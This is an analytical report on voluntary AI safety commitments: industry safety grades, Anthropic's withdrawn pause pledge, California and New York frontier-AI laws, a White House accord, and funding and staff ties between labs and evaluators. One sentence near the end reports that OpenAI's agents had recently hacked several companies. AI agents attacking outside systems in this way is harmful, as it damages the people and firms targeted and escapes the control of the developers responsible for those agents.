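The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than disclosure. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. They used public documents, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies completed. The table shows the overall grades from this edition and the two before it. It also gives numerical scores for July 2026 and for the previous summer's edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

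| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |

Small changes in these grades mean little. The experts choose their own weights, the questions change somewhat between editions, and DeepSeek rose from F to D and fell back within a year. Larger changes are more informative. Meta published a more detailed framework and reported more testing. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey.

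Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was affecting discussions inside companies (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026), though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. The institute itself notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU, and those deadlines may explain the changes better than the survey does. The institute also has to trust companies' reports of their own conduct. Axios adds that several panel members share strong concerns about advanced AI, and that Mistral, which came last, thinks the method penalises companies that release their models for others to modify.

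Face recognition offers better evidence that public scrutiny can change a product. Bommasani and colleagues recount how researchers measured error rates in systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii in 2017 and found large gaps between demographic groups. A year later the gaps had narrowed considerably in all three, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as the first three had in 2017. The companies may have differed in other ways, but this comparison is far more persuasive than a rise in disclosure scores. The auditors also measured the systems' errors directly, so the companies could not improve their results by publishing a better document.

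### The penalty for retreat

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Mowshowitz writes that almost all mainstream coverage presented this as the company backing away from its core safety promises. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself (*AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, carried by the institute). One expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

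Some critics thought the decision itself was right. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it, but still wanted the company held to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but argued that the change had made future promises harder to believe, including those of other companies.

An Anthropic executive defended the change in a TIME interview, reported by Semafor, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, conceded that the company had misjudged how policy and coordination would develop. He argued that the new commitments still had some value because they let outsiders verify more about risks and safeguards. The old policy had always allowed revisions, but Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for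 the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

The criticism returned on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), organised by the Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19.

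The signatories wanted different things. They included Tegmark and other safety campaigners, founders of other AI companies, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI developed as fast as possible. They all objected to Anthropic's power and its claim to be unusually responsible, so the statement is not simply a penalty for dropping the pause promise, a decision Anthropic had already explained. On the charge of racing, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic had endorsed the option of a pause earlier in the year, provided well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped verifiably and at the same time.

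There is little sign that the retreat did Anthropic commercial or political harm. The share sale went ahead. In July, five months after dropping the promise, Anthropic still had the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, both overall and for its safety framework, which got a B−. Critics may have driven away recruits or customers that nobody outside the company could count, and the November statement is too recent for its effects to be clear. But the panel also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pause pledges, so a customer who disapproved of Anthropic's retreat would have struggled to find a leading developer that had kept a firmer promise.

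Anthropic suffered a more visible loss, its Pentagon contract, when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for refusing, but a commentator's praise is unlikely to make up for the lost contract.

### Does punishing retreat teach companies to promise less?

The November signatories singled out Anthropic because they see it as the only company that presents itself as a safety company. They made no comparable statement about xAI, which received an F in the July index. An executive at another company could reasonably conclude that making few safety promises is safer for the company's reputation.

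This objection is strongest for promises about conditions that nobody can foresee. Mowshowitz reports Karnofsky's view that companies lack the information to choose binding commitments wisely and may later regret them. If critics punish every revision, even a careful company will avoid such promises, and the public will lose any benefit the promises would have brought.

But the public learns little from a promise that a company can drop without consequence, since a careless company would make it too. Punishing companies that back out discourages these empty promises too. Critics can also limit the damage by treating an open, early revision more leniently than a quiet breach, as Mowshowitz did, and by asking companies to state from the start which promises depend on what rivals do.

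How critics treat companies that promise nothing also matters. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no safety framework, an F in that area, well below Anthropic's grade even after its retreat. A company that makes a promise and partly retreats from it therefore still scores better than one that never makes a promise. A campaign aimed only at broken promises doesn't penalize companies that make none, so it could deter some promises that would have been useful even if the company later dropped them. Anthropic's original framework may have been such a promise, since legislators in California and New York later put the idea of a safety framework into law.

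## Expected regulation: forestalling a law, shaping it or preparing for it

A company may adopt a safety practice because it expects a law on the subject. It may want to forestall the law, give legislators a template, or start complying early because it thinks the law is coming anyway. All three motives can lead a company to publish the same policy, so outsiders have to tell them apart by how the company treats the bill and what it does once the bill passes or fails.

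### What each motive predicts

A company trying to forestall a law wants legislators, and the voters and campaigners who press them, to decide that the law is not worth pursuing. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, argue that businesses can use modest voluntary rules for this purpose. Such a company is likely to adopt safety practices when a bill is gaining support, choose ones that legislators will notice, and argue that they make the bill unnecessary. If the bill fails, the company has less reason to keep the practices.

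A company that wants a law modeled on its own practice should publish that practice in enough detail for legislators to copy. It should support bills that resemble the practice and oppose anything they add to it. The company may gain from the law, because rivals would have to pay for something it already does. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, a Cato Institute essay on environmental policy, notes that special interests use the policy process to get ahead of their rivals.

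Companies that adopt a practice to prepare for a law will probably follow the law's deadlines and wording, and go no further than the law does. OpenAI's decision to watermark ChatGPT's text only in the European Union fits this pattern. Companies will probably drop such practices if legislators repeal or delay the law.

The motives are easiest to tell apart while a bill is pending. A company that wants to forestall the bill will oppose it, one that supplied the template for it will support it, and one that is only preparing for it may take no position. But a company's motive may differ from place to place, since it can oppose a strict bill in one state while offering another state a template for a law.

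Companies also prepare for lawsuits, which can be brought under existing law. In a US negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the industry's normal practice is evidence of what was reasonable. Arbel (2026) suggests in *Catalytic Regulation* that best practices in AI safety could become a standard of reasonable care in this way. A developer that skips a precaution its rivals take would then have to explain why.

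Following industry custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the forecast. The industry had no general custom of carrying radios, but the court thought a careful owner would have had them.

The prospect of lawsuits should therefore make companies' practices more alike and put the most pressure on those that do least. It could also discourage ambitious promises, because a plaintiff could use a company's own policy to show that the company knew of a precaution and did not take it.

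### How much effort forestalls a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) uses an economic model to show how companies can forestall a pollution law by voluntarily preventing some pollution, but less than the law would require. In the model, companies first choose how much pollution to prevent voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to organise for a law. If they do, consumers and companies both lobby the government, which then sets a standard. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

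A simplified version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Let s be the companies' safety effort, and let the public's benefit from it be 100s − 50s², so that each further bit of effort adds less than the one before. A law would set s = 1, which is worth 50 to the public. Organising to get the law costs the public k, so campaigning for it is worth 50 − k. Voluntary effort v is enough to keep the public from campaigning if

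100v − 50v² ≥ 50 − k

which is the same as v ≥ 1 − √(k/50).

Companies have to do less to prevent a campaign when it is harder for people to organise. If the cost of organising, k, is 8, an effort of 0.6 is enough. The public then gets 60 − 18 = 42, the same as it would get from a campaign after subtracting k. If k = 18, an effort of 0.4 is enough, and the public gets 32. Once k reaches 50, there is no campaign even if companies make no effort.

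In the original model, the standard depends on how hard each side lobbies. If consumers can organise very cheaply, companies may find it too expensive to satisfy them and prefer to fight over the law. Companies that cannot coordinate forestall laws in fewer cases, because each wants the others to bear the cost. Maxwell and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, forestalling a law leaves both companies and consumers better off than a political fight would, because both save the cost of lobbying.

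Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release US law did not then restrict. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They were lower, relative to the value of goods shipped, in states where more people belonged to two conservation groups. The researchers treat higher membership as a sign that regulation was more likely, and their method allows for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership.

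The results fit the theory, but reputation could explain part of them. A federal law had just begun requiring companies to report their emissions, and the figures became public in 1989. Share prices fell when the figures came out, and the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than similar companies did. They may have done so because they feared a law or because they wanted to win back investors.

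Several of the model's assumptions do not hold for AI. The most important one is that voluntary effort is binding, for example because a company has built it into its production equipment. AI companies can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they like. In the example with k = 8, suppose the companies could drop their effort to zero once the campaigners had stopped pressing for the law. The public would get 0 instead of 42, and campaigners who expected this would keep pressing.

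Consumers in the model can also see how much companies are doing, but outsiders can see little of what AI developers do about security. The companies in the model are identical, whereas frontier developers differ a great deal, and legislators may regulate all of them because of the least careful one.

How hard it is to organise support for a law can also change quickly. A serious accident can suddenly get the attention of voters and legislators, so a voluntary effort that was enough to forestall a law in the spring may not be enough by autumn. Companies also have more than one government to satisfy, and a practice that reassures Congress may do nothing to stop a bill in California or Brussels.

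### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) also supports voluntary commitments, but its model relies on penalties for breaking them. In the model, two developers race for a large prize, and each can take precautions or work faster without them. A developer that skips precautions risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains.

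If skipping precautions makes a developer r times as fast, the results depend on where the risk of disaster falls relative to two thresholds, 1 − 1/r and 1 − 1/(3r). With r = 1.5, these are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, both developers do better on average if neither takes precautions. Between 33% and 78%, both would do better if both took precautions, but competition pushes them to skip them. Above 78%, developers take precautions without any outside pressure.

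Only the middle range needs intervention, but a regulator may not know in advance which range a technology is in. If it punishes all risk-taking, it may also suppress risks worth taking. Han and colleagues therefore let developers decide whether to commit to precautions. A developer that refuses faces no penalty, but one that commits and then breaks its promise can be slowed down by its rival or an outside institution.

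In simulations where developers copy whichever strategies succeed, this arrangement makes careful behaviour more common in the middle range without discouraging risk-taking in the low range. This depends on effective penalties, because when punishing a rival slows the punisher as much as the rival, some developers make a commitment and then break it.

Maxwell and colleagues treat voluntary action as a substitute for a law, whereas Han and colleagues allow for a public institution to enforce the voluntary promise. The second model also includes only the developers' gains and losses. If it included the harm a disaster would do to other people, more of the risks would be worth preventing, and leaving developers free to refuse would look much less attractive.

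### How safety frameworks became law

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies in September 2023 and became legal duties in two US states within about two years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report covering events up to June 2026, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. All nine call on developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them. CSIS finds that the most demanding bills failed, while those closer to industry practice became law.

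California shows how this happened. Senate Bill 1047 went well beyond what companies were doing. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and placed duties on auditors and suppliers of computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a report, which came out the following June and emphasised transparency. In September 2025 he signed a less demanding bill from the same senator, SB 53. New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version that December.

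The table shows what happened to two of the more demanding provisions.

| Bill | Outcome | Ability to shut models down | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Required | Required |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Omitted | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Omitted | Optional, with the same disclosure |
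| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Omitted | Required |

Both of the earlier laws nearly required outside evaluation. New York's sponsors included the requirement in their first version and removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text.

SB 53 gives a company's framework some legal force. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the company may revise the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law therefore penalizes quietly breaking a commitment more than openly weakening it, and it lets the company decide what to promise. It does not require developers to pause when a model reaches a dangerous capability, which was the most demanding part of METR's original idea.

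The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. US state bills concentrate on catastrophes, typically defined as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

Companies took different positions on SB 1047. OpenAI, which had called in 2023 for powerful models to be licensed, opposed the bill in August 2024 and said that such rules should be federal. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for amendments. After legislators made many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the bill.

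SB 53 met less resistance. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed the EU Code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, though both wanted a federal law. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Code also covers copyright and documentation, so Meta may have objected to something other than the safety duties.

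Anthropic's conduct best fits the motive of giving legislators a template. In July 2025, while legislators were working on the state bills, it published a proposed transparency law addressed to state, federal and foreign governments. The proposal covered only the largest developers and concentrated on disclosure. Legislators did not simply copy it, since both SB 53 and the RAISE Act include security requirements, which CSIS was surprised to find missing from Anthropic's proposal.

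OpenAI's letters are harder to interpret. A company would ask for federal rules if it wanted to forestall state laws and thought Congress was unlikely to pass any rules, but also if it expected to follow several sets of rules and wanted to avoid the expense.

### When federal interest faded

If companies adopt safety practices because they expect regulation, they should do less when a law becomes less likely. In the pollution example, suppose a campaign costs k = 8 but succeeds only half the time, and the public keeps the benefit of the companies' voluntary effort if the campaign fails. The effort needed to prevent a campaign then falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. If the chance of success is below 16%, no effort is needed.

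Federal regulation became less likely in 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". In December, an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws. Arbel wrote in April 2026 that there was little organised political appetite for mandates.

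Companies kept publishing safety frameworks after the administration changed. Meta released its first in February 2025, the month after the change. But some of this had little to do with federal policy. Meta and other companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Legislators in California and New York were also working on bills, and the EU's duties would soon take effect.

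Over the same period, companies weakened promises that no law required, including the pause pledges of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This is consistent with companies keeping only the parts of a practice that a law requires or soon will. Competition and the rising cost of keeping the promises could also explain it. Anthropic cited the political climate among its reasons for weakening its pledge.

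In the spring of 2026, the threat of federal rules briefly returned. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the White House considered making companies submit such models for review before release. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, spoke of releasing models only after they had been "proven safe". Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already had. The executive order that followed in June made review voluntary.

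The companies' cooperation seems to have forestalled a law, since the government settled for a voluntary scheme. But CSIS describes an administration already reluctant to regulate, so the order might have been voluntary even without the agreements. The government also did not always need new legislation to act. On June 12 it used export controls to stop people who were not US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models.

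### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

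The one-page Accord sets out four steps. Each company is to have strong internal safety controls, an internal team to monitor safety, an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the internal and outside auditors' findings. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It contains no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised to.

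Trump announced a task force to oversee the work in early October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The companies agreed on dates with the task force in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
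|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The Accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, so a company could meet every deadline before any auditor had reported. Outsiders will still be able to check in January whether each company has hired an auditor.

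Congress had been considering stronger measures. A draft Senate bill would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But by mid-September, Congress already had little chance of passing anything before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

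On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) reported that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, attended the White House meeting but promised no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). By October 1, a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

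The talks had stalled before anyone signed the Accord, so it cannot have caused the stall, but it may have made it easier for legislators not to restart them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows for later laws: "it may make sense to codify these steps".

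Companies also have reasons to sign other than fear of legislation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, an economics paper, observes that governments and companies often make voluntary agreements even without a strong threat of regulation. In this case, the administration wanted an agreement. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The companies had reason to please both a president who could affect their exports and government contracts and a public alarmed by recent AI hacking incidents.

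Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society objected that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The model by Han and colleagues supports part of this criticism, since its good results depend on penalties for developers that break their commitments. Publicity could act as a penalty, but only if the public learns what the auditors find.

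### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, two weeks after the Accord, Politico published the confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had written and had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only after convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws.

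Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the leading bill in Congress. Anthropic's reply addressed only one of their complaints, saying that the passage on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The standard for blocking a model matters at least as much, because a government that must prove imminent catastrophe may be unable to act on an early warning.

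A company might write a bill to supply the template for a law, or because it expects some law to pass and wants a mild one, which is a form of forestalling. The draft alone does not show which motive Anthropic had. Anthropic's revisions may be more informative, especially if it accepts a lower standard of proof that would make its own models easier to block.

### Can voluntary practice become a floor for law?

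Karnofsky expects legislators to build on companies' voluntary practices. METR hoped that safety frameworks would help governments decide what to require. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety hoped that the 2023 commitments would "set the stage" for binding measures.

The state laws support this view. Legislators in California and New York required safety frameworks after companies had shown that they could write them, and a much more demanding bill failed. Illinois then went beyond voluntary practice by requiring outside evaluation, which most developers had not made routine.

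Critics reply that a legislature that starts from companies' policies chooses among options the companies already accept, and may never seriously consider others. SB 53 is consistent with this criticism too, since it lets companies choose the promises it requires them to keep. If no company had published a framework, California might have passed a stronger law or none at all.

If Congress turned the Accord's four steps into law, they would become a minimum, and states such as Illinois could continue to require more unless the law also overrode state rules on frontier AI. The Senate draft, Anthropic's draft and the White House's March recommendations would all override at least some state laws.

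## Shared funders, staff moves and personal ties

Some of the people who first proposed safety frameworks had worked with, taken money from or lived with people at the companies that adopted them. Such ties could help a practice spread. An executive is more likely to hear of a proposal by a former colleague, and already has an opinion of that colleague's judgement. The author may later join the company or its board and argue for the idea there. If the author and the executive both already think advanced AI is dangerous, they can discuss what to do about it without first arguing over whether there is a problem.

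### How practices spread through shared directors

The best evidence that ties between companies spread practices comes from companies that share a director. In 1991 the sociologist Gerald Davis studied how large US companies adopted the "poison pill", a rule that makes a hostile takeover very expensive. *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (Chu and Davis, 2016) summarises the results. A company that shared a director with one earlier adopter was about 60% more likely to adopt a pill in a given period than a company with no such link. Links to three earlier adopters more than doubled the rate, and links to six raised it to about 2.5 times that of a company with none.

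In 1997 Davis and Henrich Greve compared poison pills with golden parachutes, which are large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover. Pills spread quickly among companies that shared directors, whereas parachutes spread slowly among companies in the same area. A tie between companies can therefore help spread one practice and not another, even when both are responses to the same threat.

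The shape of the whole network also affects how widely a practice spreads. A person who sits on ten boards links 45 pairs of companies. More than 90 people sat on at least five major US boards in 1974, but by 2012 only one person sat on five boards of S&P 500 companies. Chu and Davis simulated the spread of poison pills through the 1982 network and the sparser 2010 one, keeping the effect of each link the same. After 20 quarters, 62% of companies had adopted a pill in the 1982 network and 50% in the 2010 one. In the 2010 network, links to several earlier adopters could no longer explain most of the adoptions.

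Frontier developers seldom share directors, but an outside group that works with several of them can connect them in a similar way. METR, for example, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The comparison is loose because a director votes on what the company does, while an evaluator only advises.

Ties can also spread practices that don't benefit the adopters. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry found in *The Consequences to Directors of Deploying Poison Pills* that adopting poison pills hurt directors' later careers.

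### Who funds whom

The largest funder in this network is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

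In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. In its record of the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei have since married. Both Amodeis later helped found Anthropic.

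Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the outside work on AI safety. In 2022 it recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where METR began. It has also funded GovAI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

METR now draws on a wider group of donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced funding for work alongside RAND from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED. METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are not on the list, but it is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose contributors are not named.

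METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR would take donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. But METR's *Why donate?* now says it cannot accept any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier company.

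That rule does not mention investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested in that round. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and METR has received gifts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs much of Tallinn's giving. At least two of Anthropic's early investors have therefore indirectly helped to fund METR.

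People from the same circle helped oversee Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, had five trustees when Anthropic announced it in September 2023. They included Christiano; Jason Matheny, who ran RAND; and Zach Robinson, who led an umbrella organisation for effective altruist projects and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

### Karnofsky and Christiano

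Christiano led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend before he left to found ARC in 2021. He was a trustee of Anthropic when it published the first framework. In the same month, METR, then still part of ARC, published the general case for such frameworks, much of it based on his ideas. He gave up the trusteeship in 2024 to work on safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. A trustee does not write company policy, and nothing public shows that he used the position to press for a framework, but Anthropic could easily have consulted him about his idea.

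Karnofsky helped turn the idea into something companies would accept. He has written that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the concept and pitch it, and METR thanks him and Chris Painter, now one of its leaders, for help with framing and language. About a year after Anthropic published its framework, he began advising the company on how to carry it out. He joined full time in January 2025 to work mainly on the framework, and led the 2026 revision that removed the pause commitment.

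Karnofsky's career shows that a tie can bring an outside author into a company's decision-making, and that the author may not defend the original version. He co-developed the proposal, but he says he pushed for the revision for about a year. Someone who wanted Anthropic to keep its promise could not have counted on him to hold the company to the original text.

Many other people have moved between the companies and the groups that study or test them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives several examples, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their own careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The table shows some of these moves.

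| Person | Outside the companies | At a company |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | Founded METR | Earlier worked at OpenAI |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy, then a Georgetown University research centre | OpenAI's board, 2021–2023 |
| Page Hedley | Longview Philanthropy, then the evaluator Guidelight | Earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics |
| Jasmine Wang | Led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute | OpenAI in 2019 and again in 2025–2026 |
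| Mikita Balesni | Helped start the evaluator Apollo Research | OpenAI until 2026 |

Wang was an intern at OpenAI when she co-wrote the 2020 report that recommended outside audits and safety bounties.

### Did the ties cause adoption?

Companies adopted frameworks in roughly the order one would expect from their ties. Anthropic had the closest connections and went first. OpenAI followed about three months later. It had taken money from Open Philanthropy, given Karnofsky a board seat and once employed both Christiano and Barnes. Google DeepMind fits the pattern less well because it published a framework within eight months of Anthropic, despite depending on Google for money and having no comparable grant.

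Companies with few such ties published safety frameworks later. METR's list of published frameworks in February 2025 included Meta and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi. By then, sixteen companies had promised governments at the Seoul summit that they would publish frameworks by a set date, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025). That promise explains the later adoptions better than personal ties do.

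Even the early pattern may not show that ties had any effect, because people who already agree tend to form ties. Suppose that half of all companies have leaders who worry about AI. Of these companies, 80% have ties to safety groups and 80% adopt a framework. Among the other companies, both figures are 20%. Within each group, companies with ties are no more likely to adopt a framework than companies without them. Overall, 68% of companies with ties would still adopt a framework, compared with 32% of those without.

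This problem is worse for AI safety than for poison pills. Companies that share a director are connected, in Chu and Davis's words, "as a by-product" of choosing people for their boards, and few would have chosen directors for their views on takeover defences. Tallinn and Moskovitz had supported work on AI risk for years before they invested in Anthropic, and its founders had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. The investors and founders therefore shared an interest in AI safety before anyone proposed a framework.

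Shared concern explains why Anthropic wanted some kind of safety policy, but it less easily explains why Anthropic chose this design, under nearly the same name, in the month when METR published its own version. Contact between the authors is the obvious reason. Ties probably affected the timing and form of Anthropic's framework more than whether the company would have a safety policy at all.

Shared funders and personal ties were not enough to get an expensive proposal adopted. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, had also been Anthropic's lead investor in 2021, but neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer announced a pause. Six months later Anthropic published its framework, which promised to stop only under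 certain conditions. The two proposals differed much more in cost than in their backers' personal connections to the company.

Staff also carry ideas between rival companies without help from funders. According to Korbak and colleagues, Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a letter that used the term. In September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on September 12 that OpenAI would follow. The idea spread quickly, but OpenAI's agents had recently hacked several companies, so both executives had reason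 to act even without influence from their staff.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, and critics soon asked whether a group so close to Anthropic could judge it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that opponents attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. Kevin Bass (2026) made a crude version of the charge, posting that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" because Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares, which he valued at over $7.7 billion, and funds groups that support METR. He has not shown that the valuation is right, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Even if his figures are correct, they show only that some of METR's backers may gain when Anthropic does well, which is a much weaker claim than that Anthropic pays METR.

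Gyges (2026) makes a better case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also points out that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

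Written rules have not closed these gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR, has issued a standard for independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

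METR's defenders can point to its rules on money and to what its leaders have given up. Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict of interest. She has also acknowledged that conflicting incentives can affect METR. Her main argument for staying close to the companies is that their safety claims increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore needs staff who could otherwise work at those companies, since even an independent evaluator might miss problems without them, and it has to compete against very high salaries to hire them.

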